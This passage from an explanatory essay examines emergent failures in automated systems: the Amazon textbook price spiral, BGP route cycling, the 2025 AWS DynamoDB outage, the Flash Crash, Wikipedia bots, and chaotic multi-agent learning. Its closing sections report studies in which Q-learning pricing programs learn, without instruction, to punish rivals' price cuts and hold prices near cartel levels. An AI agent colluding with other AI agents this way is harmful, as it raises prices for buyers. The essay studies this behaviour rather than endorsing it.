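Neither result prevents anybody from proving that a particular program is correct. Stepney and colleagues' electronic purse had such a proof. Engineers can also choose designs whose properties are easy to prove. For example, if every aisle in a garage is one-way and every robot obeys the arrows, no two robots can meet head-on, however many there are.

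In practice, the number of possible states is a more common obstacle. A program with only 300 bits of memory can have more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. Verification tools can often treat huge groups of states as one, but Harel and colleagues still expect this "state explosion" to confine formal verification to components or simplified models of a whole system. Components that use neural networks are especially difficult to verify because engineers struggle to specify exactly what those components should do.

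Even a perfect checker would need a description of the surroundings and a statement of what counts as correct, so these theorems matter less to the argument than people sometimes suggest. The proof about the one-way garage doesn't cover a visitor who turns an arrow around. Harel and colleagues quote the computer scientist Donald Knuth's warning about bugs in code that he had only proved correct, not tried. They add that trying a program can reveal things nobody had thought to ask about.

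### Restricting the operating domain

The most practical objection is that a machine doesn't have to work everywhere. Its makers can specify the places, weather, speeds and users it is designed for, which engineers call its operating domain, and keep it from operating outside that domain. According to IIHS, no existing vehicle can drive itself in all conditions. Waymo's cars drive themselves without supervision, but only under certain conditions.

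If the owner of the garage fixes 8 of the 20 features, for example by keeping the lights on and the floor dry, the remaining 12 have 5¹², or about 244 million, combinations. The simulator that needed 3,000 years would then finish in less than three days.

Restricting a machine to a set domain works best where one organisation controls the surroundings, as in a fenced warehouse. A company can choose which city streets its machines use, but it cannot control who walks into the road. A machine may also have to recognise when it has left its domain. Fog can thicken gradually, and a car may struggle to measure it if the fog is also impairing its cameras.

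Companies also have commercial reasons to extend the domain. In 2026 Waymo was preparing to carry passengers in Denver, where it snows heavily, and had announced plans for London and Singapore, where people drive on the left. Each expansion again puts the cars in unfamiliar places. A restricted domain is still the best available answer, as long as companies don't extend it beyond what the evidence supports.

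### Relying on learned generalisation

Another objection is that modern machines don't use lists. Engineers train them on examples, and the machines respond to new situations that resemble those examples. A car does not need an entry for every possible pedestrian to stop for one it has never seen.

Atlanta is a useful test because Waymo added it to its published safety comparison only in 2026. Waymo (2026) reported that its overall safety performance remained strong with Atlanta included. By the end of June, its cars there had been in about 7 injury-causing crashes, while human drivers would have had about 56 over the same distance. That difference is too large to attribute to chance, but the cars had not driven far enough to support conclusions about serious injuries.

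So learned behaviour can carry over to a new city, at least after whatever preparation Waymo did there. Atlanta is also quite similar to the other four places, with American road rules and little snow. The results are much weaker evidence of how the car would respond to a flood, a new kind of vehicle or someone who has studied how to trick it.

Sifakis is more pessimistic. He sees no technical basis for the hope that larger models will develop reasoning by themselves, and says that AI systems are opaque and learn their behaviour from data instead of following a design. He is right that this makes their reliability hard to prove, but it doesn't follow that they are unreliable. Waymo's injury figures are good evidence that some of them perform well in the conditions where they have driven.

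### People also meet the unforeseen

Human drivers also learn to drive without a complete list of the situations they might face. *Expecting the Unexpected* opens with a television picture from Japan in 2011 of motorists turning their cars around as a tsunami approaches. Some of them had probably never considered what to do in that situation. Marron and colleagues point out that people deal with the unexpected all the time, "sometimes successfully and sometimes less so", and that courts judge them by what a reasonable person would have done.

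Human drivers do not set a very high standard. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American traffic death rate at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, with no improvement. Human drivers don't come close to Sifakis's target either. At an average speed of 25 miles an hour, the human benchmark in Waymo's comparison is one serious-injury crash in about 190,000 hours, which is more than 500 times his target rate. Waymo's rate would be nearly 30 times the target. Both rates include crashes that were somebody else's fault, so neither measures only the driver's failures.

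A machine can have general rules for unlisted situations, much as people do, so it should not need a complete list before it goes into service. But an examiner can license a person after a short driving test because the examiner already knows a lot about people, including that they recognise a wave and want to get away from it. A machine that passes the same test may not share those traits.

Machines that run the same software can also make the same mistake. One human driver may misjudge a flooded road while the next turns back, but ten thousand cars with the same software could all drive into the water.

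## How machines with fixed rules produce results nobody intended

Machines can also cause trouble in situations their designers did list, when each machine responds as intended but the responses combine badly.

In *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems* (2006), the computer scientist Jeffrey Mogul proposed sorting such failures into classes so that engineers could recognise them sooner. His classes include these six:

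- **Thrashing.** A computer short of memory spends most of its time moving data to and from the disk.
- **Synchronisation.** Routers that should send updates at different times fall into step and overload the network.
- **Oscillation.** The system keeps swinging between states, like the room whose radiator responds ten minutes late.
- **Deadlock.** Each party waits for another, so none can move, like the two parking robots in the aisle.
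- **Livelock.** The parties stay busy but get nowhere, like two people in a corridor who keep stepping aside in the same direction.
- **Phase change.** A slight increase in load makes performance collapse, as a few extra cars can turn moving traffic into a jam.

*The Singularity Theory of Concurrent Programs* (2025) describes livelock as the subtler counterpart of deadlock. A monitor that only checks whether a program is active will not detect livelock.

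Rushby points out in *Emergent Misbehavior* that most of Mogul's examples concern slow or unfair service rather than outright failure. But similar mechanisms can also produce absurd prices and shut down services.

### A $23.7 million book about flies

In spring 2011, a researcher in biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook from 1992. Amazon listed 15 used copies, starting at $35.54. It also listed two new copies, which cost $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95 according to Nanopolitan's *Internet Meme of the Day* (2011).

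Eisen checked the prices every day and worked out the pattern. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. Several hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. A full round therefore multiplied bordeebook's price by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

After *n* rounds, the price was 1.268ⁿ times its starting value. At that rate, a $100 book costs about $1,080 after 10 rounds, $11,600 after 20, and more than $23 million after 52.

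The formula fits the real prices closely. Ten rounds multiply a price by 10.78, which takes bordeebook's $2,198,177.95 almost exactly to the peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April.

Each rule made sense to the seller using it. Profnath wanted to be the cheapest seller by a slight margin. Bordeebook probably had no copy, as Eisen guessed in remarks reported in Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*. It would have had to buy one from another seller after a customer ordered, so it had to charge more than the other seller did.

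If the two multipliers are *a* and *b*, the price grows without limit when *ab* is greater than 1, shrinks towards zero when *ab* is less than 1, and stays where it started when *ab* is exactly 1. Two sellers using profnath's rule would have lowered the price by about 0.3 percent a round, while two using bordeebook's would have raised it by 61 percent. Whether the price is stable therefore depends on the product of the two multipliers, and each seller had chosen only one of them.

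To settle at a sensible price, at least one rule needs something fixed in it, such as the seller's costs. Suppose bordeebook had charged $20 plus 0.9 times profnath's price. Its price after each round would be

new price = 20 + 0.898 × old price

This settles at 20 ÷ (1 − 0.898), or about $197, whatever the starting price. In general, a rule of the form "new price = *c* + *m* × old price" settles if *m* is between −1 and 1. A price ceiling in either program would also have stopped the climb.

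Unlike pricing programs that learn, these two never changed their multipliers, so anyone who watched the prices for a few days could work out the multipliers. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) reports that profnath eventually noticed and stepped in. The episode was funny partly because it was slow; if both programs had repriced every second, the price would have risen from $100 to $23 million in less than a minute.

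### Three networks that can't settle on a route

The internet consists of thousands of independently run networks. They use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell their neighbours which destinations they can reach, and each network ranks the available routes by its own criteria, such as cost. These rankings can conflict so that the networks keep switching routes and never settle.

In BAD GADGET, the simplest example in Griffin and Wilfong's *An Analysis of BGP Convergence Properties* (1999), three networks each have a direct route to the same destination, but each prefers to go through a particular neighbour. Feamster, Johari and Balakrishnan trace a version in *Stable Policy Routing with Provider Independence* (2005) in which network 1 prefers to go through 3, 3 through 2, and 2 through 1. No network accepts a longer detour, so each can go through its neighbour only while that neighbour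 is using its direct route.

| Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Through 1 | Direct | Network 1 switches to its preferred route through 3. Network 2 can no longer go through 1, so it goes direct. |
| Through 3 | Direct | Direct | Network 3 switches to its preferred route through 2. Network 1 can no longer go through 3, so it goes direct. |
| Direct | Direct | Through 2 | Network 2 switches to its preferred route through 1. Network 3 can no longer go through 2, so it goes direct. |

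This brings the networks back to the first row, and the cycle starts again.

A different starting point doesn't help, because no stable arrangement exists. Griffin and Wilfong prove this by checking all sixteen possible arrangements, which symmetry reduces to six. A shorter proof starts from the fact that in a stable arrangement, a network goes through its neighbour exactly when that neighbour goes direct. Direct and indirect routes would therefore have to alternate around the circle, which is impossible with an odd number of networks. For example, if network 1 goes direct, then 2 goes through 1 and 3 has to go direct, but then 1 would rather go through 3. Four networks with the same kind of preference could settle in either of two ways.

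Griffin and Wilfong admit that BAD GADGET looks contrived, so they built a more plausible example called SURPRISE. Three networks all prefer to reach a popular website through a fast fourth network, and their routes are stable. Each also has a backup preference that has never been used, and one of these is out of date because the network's administrators have been too busy to change it. When the fast network's link to the website fails, the three networks fall back on their backup preferences and begin to cycle through routes exactly as in BAD GADGET.

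Such conflicts are hard to find beforehand. Networks may keep their preferences private, and even somebody who knew them all would face an NP-complete problem, which no known method solves quickly in every large case. Larger groups have too many arrangements to check one by one. If 20 networks all had links to one another and to the destination, there would be about 10²⁵ arrangements instead of sixteen. Operators can slow the switching by ignoring routes that change too often, but this doesn't stop it. Switching caused by conflicting preferences also looks the same as switching caused by a faulty router.

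In 1999, Griffin and Wilfong knew of no case where this had happened in practice. Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong (2002), in *The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing*, still could not say whether conflicting preferences had caused any of the instability that engineers had observed. Rules that restrict how networks rank routes can prevent the problem, but they take away some of each network's independence.

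*Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) describes two controllers in a mobile phone network, one that increases capacity for users and another that switches off equipment to save energy. Each may meet its own objective while the service gets worse. Current safeguards mostly follow fixed rules, and some reverse a change only after performance has dropped. Belter and Głąbowski say that ensuring several such controllers work together predictably is an open problem.

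Timing can also decide whether machines settle. In another of Griffin and Wilfong's examples, each of two networks is set to send traffic through the other when it can. If both switch to these routes at the same moment, both routes break and both networks return to their direct routes, a cycle that can repeat indefinitely. If either network switches alone, they settle at once. Griffin and Wilfong thought an endless cycle unlikely because the networks would have to keep switching at the same moment. But even a single coincidence can do lasting damage if it leaves the system unable to repair itself.

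### How redundant programs took down a database

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power to other companies. Late on 19 October 2025, its customers in northern Virginia lost access to DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the outage to the software that maintains DynamoDB's entries in the Domain Name System, the internet's address book.

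A program called the Planner writes plans that list which machines should receive traffic. AWS runs three copies of a second program, the Enactor, in separate locations to apply the plans, so that the work continues if one copy fails. Before an Enactor applies a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied.

With invented plan numbers, the sequence was this:

1. Enactor A confirms that plan 10 is newer than plan 9 and starts applying it to a list of addresses. Unusual delays hold it up.
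2. The Planner keeps writing new plans. Enactor B takes plan 50 and quickly applies it to every address.
3. Enactor A reaches DynamoDB's main regional address. Its check is now out of date, so it replaces plan 50 with plan 10.
4. Enactor B finishes by deleting plans much older than its own. Plan 10 is one of them, although it is now in use.
5. The main address has no machines listed. Without an active plan, the system is in an inconsistent state, and no Enactor can apply another plan.

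The delay, the check and the deletion were all harmless by themselves. Repeating Enactor A's check at the moment of the change would have prevented step 3. AWS had added the redundant copies to make the system more resilient, but they also allowed one program to delete what another had just put in place.

The failure began at 11:48 pm. Engineers identified the problem at 12:38 am and had restored the addresses by 2:25 am, but a second failure continued after the first had ended.

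AWS also rents out virtual machines, which run on many physical servers. A management program must hold a lease on a server to start a new virtual machine there, and it has to renew each lease every few minutes. Many leases expired while the database was down. When the database came back, the program tried to renew them all, but the work took so long that attempts timed out before it could finish them. The program then queued new attempts, which made the queue longer, in what AWS calls "congestive collapse".

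Suppose 12,000 servers need leases, the manager can process 1,000 requests a minute, and each request expires after five minutes. The first 5,000 requests succeed, but the other 7,000 expire, and 7,000 retries join the queue behind them. If the manager still has to process the expired requests, it takes seven minutes to reach the retries, which have also expired by then. Another 7,000 requests arrive every five minutes and the manager can process only 5,000 in that time, so the backlog keeps growing and the manager never issues another lease, even though it is working at full speed.

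Emptying the queue once lets the system recover. The 7,000 servers then send fresh requests, and 5,000 succeed in the first five minutes and the other 2,000 soon afterwards. The real engineers did something similar at 4:14 am, when they limited incoming work and began restarting the managers, which cleared their queues. By 5:28 every server had a lease.

Researchers call a failure metastable when it persists after its trigger has gone. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) describes this kind of failure as an emergent property, sustained by feedback loops between components that each work correctly.

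A third problem followed at AWS. Some new machines went into service before their network settings had arrived, so automatic health checks on them failed, then passed, then failed again. The checking system repeatedly removed healthy equipment and put it back. This added to the system's workload, which delayed the checks and set off automatic measures that removed more capacity. Engineers stopped the cycle at 9:36 am by switching off the automatic removal. AWS says the whole event ended at 2:20 pm, more than fourteen hours after it began.

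### The objection that these are ordinary bugs

In *11/3 Reviews*, a set of student responses to Mogul's paper, Gomez (2009) argues that emergence may be the wrong idea here. Ants and drivers act without knowing what the whole system is doing, but programmers usually have an overall view of their software. If they fail to predict its behaviour, they have simply built a buggy system. Rushby also suspects that most such failures are "just unexpected", though he thinks it may still be useful to treat them as a separate kind.

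The objection applies well to the AWS failure, which was both emergent and a bug. AWS wrote both the Planner and the Enactor. It calls the cause a "latent race condition", a hidden error that appears only when events happen in a particular order, and it promised to fix the error before switching the software back on.

The objection doesn't work for the book or the three networks, because nobody had the overall view. Bordeebook's programmer could not have found the number 0.9983 in Bordeebook's code, because it was in somebody else's program. It is hard to call an error a bug in either company's software if the two companies could only have seen it together. They could still have noticed the symptoms, and a price ceiling would have been a sensible precaution for any bookseller.

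### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Programs with different owners also meet in financial markets, but there they respond in fractions of a second. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. Staff at two federal regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed what happened in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

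At 2:32 pm, a large investor began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The value of an E-Mini follows the S&P 500 index of American shares. The investor used a program with a target of selling 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes. Earlier that year, a sale of the same size had taken the investor more than five hours, partly because the investor had used both human traders and programs that took price into account.

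Volume is usually a reasonable sign of how much a market can absorb. That afternoon, high-speed traders bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This trading, which the regulators called a "hot potato" effect, raised the volume without bringing in buyers who wanted to keep the contracts, and the higher volume made the selling program sell faster.

As a simplified estimate of this loop's strength, suppose every 1,000 contracts the program sells lead to 5,000 trades in the next minute as traders pass them on. The program responds by selling 9% of that number, or 450, which lead to 2,250 trades and 203 more sales, and so on, until it has sold about 1,800 in total. The loop would run away by itself, as the book price did, only if each contract changed hands more than about 11 times a minute, since 0.09 × 11.1 is about 1. So the loop may have sped up the sale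 considerably, but a severe price fall also required buyers to leave the market.

Between 2:41 and 2:44 pm, the E-Mini fell by about 3 percent. The value of standing offers to buy it dropped to about $58 million, less than 1 percent of that morning's level. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but together they bought only about 200 more than they sold. At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds, and prices then began to recover.

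Individual shares had a separate crisis. Many firms' programs were designed to stop trading after unusual price movements so that people could check the data. This precaution was sensible for one firm, but it removed buyers when many firms took it at once. Some sell orders then met "stub quotes", placeholder offers at absurd prices that nobody had expected to trade at. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent away from the securities' values moments earlier. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

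CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, disputed the regulators' emphasis on one seller, replying that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 percent of the day's E-Mini volume. In 2015 American authorities charged a trader in London, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the fall by placing large false orders, and he later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing false orders. One party may have been manipulating the market deliberately. These are good reasons to doubt that the selling program alone started the crash. They cast less doubt on the hot-potato trading and the disappearance of buyers, which the regulators reconstructed from trading records.

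### Why people could not step in

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow used two ideas to explain why some technologies have accidents that their operators struggle to stop. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that operators did not expect and cannot easily see. Tight coupling means that one event quickly causes the next and nobody can safely pause the process. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a timetable error can wait a few days to be fixed, whereas a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. Perrow argued that a nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled, and that serious accidents should therefore be expected there, even if they are rare.

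The book-pricing loop was loosely coupled. A day's delay did no real harm, and either seller could have corrected a price at any time during those weeks, but nobody was checking.

The futures market was tightly coupled. In the last 14 seconds before the pause, more than 1,900 contracts traded each second, too fast for anyone to read a screen and decide what to do. Only another automatic rule could act quickly enough. Regulators later added limits on how far the price of a share could move.

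At AWS, the harder problem was complexity. The engineers had hours, but they took 50 minutes to identify which part of the system had failed. The failure also affected some of the internal tools they needed, so they had to repair those first. When the lease manager collapsed, they had no established recovery procedure and worked cautiously to avoid making things worse. Customers also had trouble reporting problems. The support site switched to another region as designed, and it could bypass the account system if that system didn't respond. But the account system returned invalid data, so the site locked out legitimate users.

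Household devices can have a small version of the same problem. A column in Communications of the ACM describes people who use a phone number or an email account as the backup for their other logins. Someone who cancels the number may later be locked out of the email account, and then out of everything else.

Perrow thought tight coupling and complexity made opposite demands on an organisation. Tight coupling requires an immediate response prescribed in advance, while complexity requires people on the spot to investigate and improvise. He also warned that safety devices add further interactions, which closely fits the case of the redundant Enactors.

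His theory is weaker at predicting accidents. He placed technologies on a chart by judgement, with no way to measure complexity or coupling, and almost any system can look complex after an accident. Some organisations, such as aircraft carrier crews, have also run complex, tightly coupled operations for long periods with few serious accidents. But designers can often change how tightly a system is coupled. AWS, for example, promised to limit how much capacity a load balancer could remove when health checks failed, which would give people more time to find out whether the checks were right.

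### Do Wikipedia's bots fight?

In all these cases it was obvious that something had gone wrong. This can be much harder to tell from records alone, as a dispute about Wikipedia shows. Volunteers there run bots, programs that make routine edits such as correcting links. *Even good bots fight*, a 2017 paper by Milena Tsvetkova and colleagues, counted how often bots reverted (undid) one another's edits. Over ten years, a bot on the English Wikipedia reverted other bots 105 times on average, compared with about 3 for human editors.

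One of the researchers, Yasseri (2017), wrote in *Never mind killer robots* that pairs of bots had undone each other's edits for years without anybody noticing. The bots worked together much more efficiently on the German Wikipedia than on the Portuguese one, although their rules and technology were similar, and he attributed this to differences between the people who ran them. He also warned that unpredictability grows exponentially as bots are added. Whether it does depends on what one counts, because the number of possible combinations of the bots' states grows exponentially, as it did with the features of the garage, but the number of pairs grows rapidly but not exponentially, from 45 with ten bots to 4,950 with a hundred.

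Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker repeated the analysis later that year and also examined what the edits were for. They concluded that the overwhelming majority of these reverts were routine work, and often cooperation. Suppose an editor renames an article, and a bot updates an old link to point to the new name. A year later, editors decide that the first name was better and change it back, and another bot restores the original link. This counts as one bot reverting another, although both bots did their jobs correctly and only the editors disagreed. Other reverts came from a planned change in how Wikipedia stored links between languages, when bots removed large numbers of links that earlier bots had added.

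Geiger and Halfaker have the better argument, because counting reverts does not separate fights from maintenance. They found some real conflicts, but these were rare. Anyone who looked for trouble in AWS's records by counting how often one Enactor replaced a plan that another had applied would have the same problem. Enactors do this routinely, and the replacement that emptied the address on 19 October differed from the others only in the age of the plan.

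## Machines that learn from one another

Programs that learn are harder to predict than the two booksellers' programs because they change their own rules with experience. When several share a market or a garage, each learns about others that are also changing.

Suppose ten parking robots can use a west or an east aisle, and a trip takes 20 seconds plus 4 seconds for every robot using that aisle. On Monday, three robots use the west aisle, where trips take 32 seconds, and seven use the east aisle, where trips take 48 seconds. If one robot switches to the west aisle, its trip falls to 36 seconds, so it has learned something useful. If all seven switch, all ten robots use the west aisle on Tuesday and every trip takes 60 seconds. If they all then move to the empty east aisle on Wednesday, every trip takes 60 seconds again.

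The swing stops if only one robot can switch each night. By Wednesday each aisle has five robots, every trip takes 40 seconds, and a robot that switched would need 44. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, an arrangement in which no participant can do better by changing only its own choice.

### Why the usual guarantees lapse

In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, Kephart and Chess could not guarantee that machines that learn from one another would ever reach stable behavior, because the strong theory covers a single machine learning in fairly static surroundings. An autonomic element's surroundings consist largely of other elements that are adapting to it.

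Q-learning is a common method in which a program estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring in each situation. After trying an action, the program moves its estimate a little towards the result. If the surroundings follow fixed rules and the program tries every action in every situation often enough, its estimates converge on the right values.

Sridharan and Tesauro, in *Multi-Agent Q-Learning and Regression Trees for Automated Pricing Decisions*, point out that this guarantee no longer holds when several programs adapt at once, because each changes the others' surroundings. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that the theorem assumes the other agents stay the same, which is necessarily false when they are all learning.

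Learning can still succeed without the guarantee, as the robots with five in each aisle show. But a 2006 result by Hart and Mas-Colell, cited in the same paper, shows a limit on what any general rule can achieve when players know their own payoffs but not anybody else's. No fixed rule that looks back only one round will reliably lead such players to an equilibrium in every game that has one in which nobody randomises. Looking back two rounds and acting partly at random is enough. The difficulty arises because no single player knows enough to calculate an equilibrium, although the players collectively do.

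### IBM's pricebots

Kephart had already seen learning programs fail to settle. In *Dynamic pricing by software agents*, Kephart, Hanson and Greenwald (2000) simulated "pricebots", programs that set prices for sellers. In one experiment, five sellers offered the same product, which cost them nothing to make. A quarter of the buyers checked one price, a quarter compared two, and half compared all five. Buyers' maximum prices were spread evenly between 0 and 1.

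The simplest pricebots to analyse were short-sighted ones, which chose the most profitable price until somebody else changed theirs. The cheapest seller gets everyone who compares five prices, two fifths of those who compare two and a fifth of those who check one, or 65 percent altogether. At a price *p*, a fraction 1 − *p* of them will buy, so the seller's profit per buyer in the market is

0.65 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

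A seller that stops trying to be cheapest keeps only the 5 percent of buyers who check only its price. Its most profitable price is then 0.5, which earns 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0125. Undercutting earns more than this until the price falls to about 0.0196, where the two profits are equal. One pricebot then raises its price back to 0.5, the others undercut it, and the price war starts again.

These pricebots followed a fixed rule. The IBM researchers also gave Q-learning to pricebots in a market with only two sellers, so that they could take later profits into account. Against a short-sighted rival, a learner learned to shorten the price war. When the price fell below about 0.2, the learner cut its own price straight to 0.037, and the rival raised its price back to 0.5 in response. The learner earned 0.1089 per period instead of 0.0892, and the rival gained almost as much.

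In *Pseudo-Convergent Q-Learning by Competitive Pricebots*, Kephart and Tesauro (2000) studied two competing pricing programs that both used Q-learning. When the programs gave little weight to future profits, they settled on the same policy. When they gave future profits more weight, they nearly settled on two different policies, one more profitable than the other, but small parts of each policy kept changing unpredictably. Kephart and Tesauro say that this "pseudo-convergent" solution has no counterpart in ordinary Q-learning.

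The two learning sellers earned almost as much as a cartel would have, at the buyers' expense. Prices never fell below 0.44, and the sellers earned 0.1254 and 0.1171. A cartel charging 0.5 would have earned each of them 0.125, so together they made 97 percent of a cartel's profits.

This evidence comes from markets with two sellers because the tables of estimates grow too large as more sellers are added. With 50 possible prices, a table covering every combination has 2,500 entries for two sellers and more than 312 million for five. Programs in larger markets have to use approximations, which make the prices they settle on even harder to predict.

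### Chaos in rock-paper-scissors

Learning can also be unpredictable in a game as simple as rock-paper-scissors. In *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002) found chaos in two players learning it. The rules of the system left nothing to chance, but tiny differences at the start grew so quickly that long-range forecasts failed.

Each player has a probability of choosing each move and keeps adjusting it:

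rate of change of a move's probability = its probability × (its average score − the player's overall average score)

If a player chooses rock half the time and rock scores 0.2 above the player's average, the probability of choosing rock rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. In the model, players adjust smoothly, respond to averages and never forget, so chance has no effect.

The game has only one equilibrium, in which both players choose each move a third of the time. When ties scored zero, as in the ordinary game, the players' strategies cycled regularly instead of settling there. Sato and colleagues then gave one player a gain for every tie and the other an equal loss. They compare this to two broadcasters filling the same time slot for an audience that prefers sport to news, news to drama and drama to sport. If both show sport, the one with better programmes wins the tie.

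Three of the five tabulated starting points led to chaos when a tie was worth 0.25, and four did when it was worth 0.5. In the most chaotic case, the gap between two runs with almost identical starting points doubled about every 11 units of the model's time, so measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely would extend a forecast by only about 112 units.

The outcome was unpredictable in detail, and the players' scores varied more from moment to moment than at the equilibrium, but their average score was the same.

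Sato and colleagues also conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners will end up either at the equilibrium or in chaos, because neither leaves anything for an opponent to exploit. An opponent can spot and exploit a regular pattern in how a player learns, so such a pattern is a sign that the player's learning method is too crude. The conjecture is plausible, but their experiment did not test it, because neither player could look ahead.

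### More moves and more players

A game with a special tie rule could be an oddity. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, a preprint of work published in 2013, therefore generated games at random. Two players had 50 moves each, and after every step they updated a score for each move:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + latest average payoff

The setting α is the rate at which a player forgets past payoffs. If α is 0.01, a payoff from 100 steps ago has 37 percent of its original weight, but if α is 0.5, a payoff from only ten steps ago has 0.1 percent. The players favoured moves with higher scores, and a second setting, β, determined how strongly.

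*The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Galla and Farmer, 2016) extended the model to larger groups. The outcome depends mainly on how much the players' interests conflict and on the ratio of α to β.

| Players' interests | Short memory or weak response to scores | Long memory or strong response to scores |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | One stable outcome | One of several stable outcomes |
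| Unrelated | One stable outcome | Often cycles or chaos |
| Opposed | One stable outcome | Chaos |

The boundaries are blurred, and two games with the same settings can behave differently. In the most chaotic two-player games, the probability of a move could be very high for a while and then fall as low as 10⁻⁷². Payoffs went through quiet periods and sudden bursts, much as prices do in financial markets. Galla and Farmer suggest that complicated games may normally produce these bursts, but the resemblance is not strong evidence that real markets work this way.

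In these models, competing machines with longer memories were less steady. A long memory lets small advantages accumulate until a player commits heavily to one move, which gives its opponent a strong reason to change.

Sanders and colleagues found that the range of settings that reliably leads to a single stable outcome shrinks towards zero as the number of players grows. They relied on calculation for large groups because simulation was impractical. Simulating a game with ten players and ten moves each requires generating 100 billion random payoffs before play starts.

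Their model also lets every player affect every other. Real machines often deal with only a few neighbours, and Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, show that this can make a big difference. They prove that Q-learners in a smoothed version of the method settle on a unique outcome if each one explores enough, meaning that it chooses lower-scoring actions often enough. One version of the condition is

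exploration rate > largest effect of one neighbour on the reward × number of neighbours

Suppose one neighbour can change an agent's reward by at most 1. In a ring, each agent has two neighbours, so an exploration rate just above 2 is enough for a ring of any size. If 100 agents all affect one another, the rate has to exceed 99.

Agents that explore at these rates settle, but they often choose the worse action. Given two actions, one worth 1 more than the other, an agent with a rate of 2 chooses the better one about 62 percent of the time. At a rate of 99, it does so 50.25 percent of the time, which is almost random. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so agents may settle with less exploration. If every pair of neighbours has exactly opposed interests, any amount of exploration is enough.

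*Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) found a similar effect in a version of Matching Pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The players settled at the equilibrium when they explored, but their learning became chaotic when they didn't. A parking robot that explores by taking the slower aisle loses a few seconds, but experimenting near a child could be dangerous.

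It is uncertain how far any of this applies to current machines. *Complex dynamics in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick game* (2026) reports growing evidence that chaos is the norm in various competitive games, and that competition and memory loss largely determine whether learning settles. But *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the standard equations omit much of how modern programs learn, including neural networks and the reuse of stored experience. It also lists chaos among the field's major difficulties, so these omissions don't show that modern programs avoid it. The models are more useful for identifying risky designs, such as long memories and strong reactions among competitors, than for forecasting what a particular fleet will do.

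### Pricing programs that learn not to compete

When learning machines settle into stable behavior, the result can be bad for everybody else, as it would have been for the IBM pricebots' customers. Emilio Calvano and three fellow economists examined this more thoroughly in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020).

In Calvano and colleagues' main experiment, two Q-learning programs sold similar products that cost 1 to make. Each program could choose from 15 prices and kept a record of only the prices both had charged in the previous period. The programs could not communicate and were given no information about how demand worked. They were designed only to maximize long-run profit, with each period counting for 95 percent as much as the one before. The researchers ran each version of the experiment 1,000 times.

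In this market, competing sellers would charge about 1.47 and earn 0.22 each per period, while a cartel would charge about 1.92 and earn 0.34 each. The researchers measured results on a scale between these two:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (cartel profit − competitive profit)

The programs typically achieved a gain of 70 to 90 percent. In the main example it was 85 percent, or a profit of about 0.32 per program.

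High prices alone do not show that the programs had learned to cooperate, because the programs may instead have failed to learn to compete. The researchers therefore forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its price in response, and over the next five to seven periods both gradually returned to roughly their old prices.

That response makes undercutting unattractive. With the researchers' demand formula, a seller that cuts its price from 1.92 to 1.60 while its rival's price stays the same raises its profit from 0.34 to about 0.41. If both then spend even one period at the competitive price, the seller loses more than it gained. The programs learned to punish price cuts without anybody programming them to, which makes the result a good example of an emergent outcome. The profit gain fell to 64 percent with three sellers and to 56 percent with four.

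One objection is that the programs needed about 850,000 periods on average to settle in the main example. A shop that changed its prices once a day would need more than 2,300 years. One that changed them every minute would need about a year and seven months, during which its costs, customers and competitors would have to stay the same. A company could train its program in a simulation first, but its real rivals might behave differently from the simulated ones. Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel examined the method in *Artificial Collusion* (2022) and saw no immediate reason for alarm.

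The way a program learns also affects the prices it sets. *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) compared programs that learn only from the price they charged with programs that also work out what other prices would have earned. The two kinds produced markedly different prices. When the programs gave no weight to future profits, the second kind reached competitive prices if their calculations were perfect. The threat of later punishment can't influence a program that ignores the future, so if its prices stay high, poor learning is a better explanation than cooperation. Calvano and colleagues' forced price cut helps to tell these two explanations apart.

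### Evidence from German petrol stations

Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu tested for a similar effect in a real market. Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. The economists did not know which stations had bought it, so they looked for sudden shifts in behaviour, such as much more frequent price changes.

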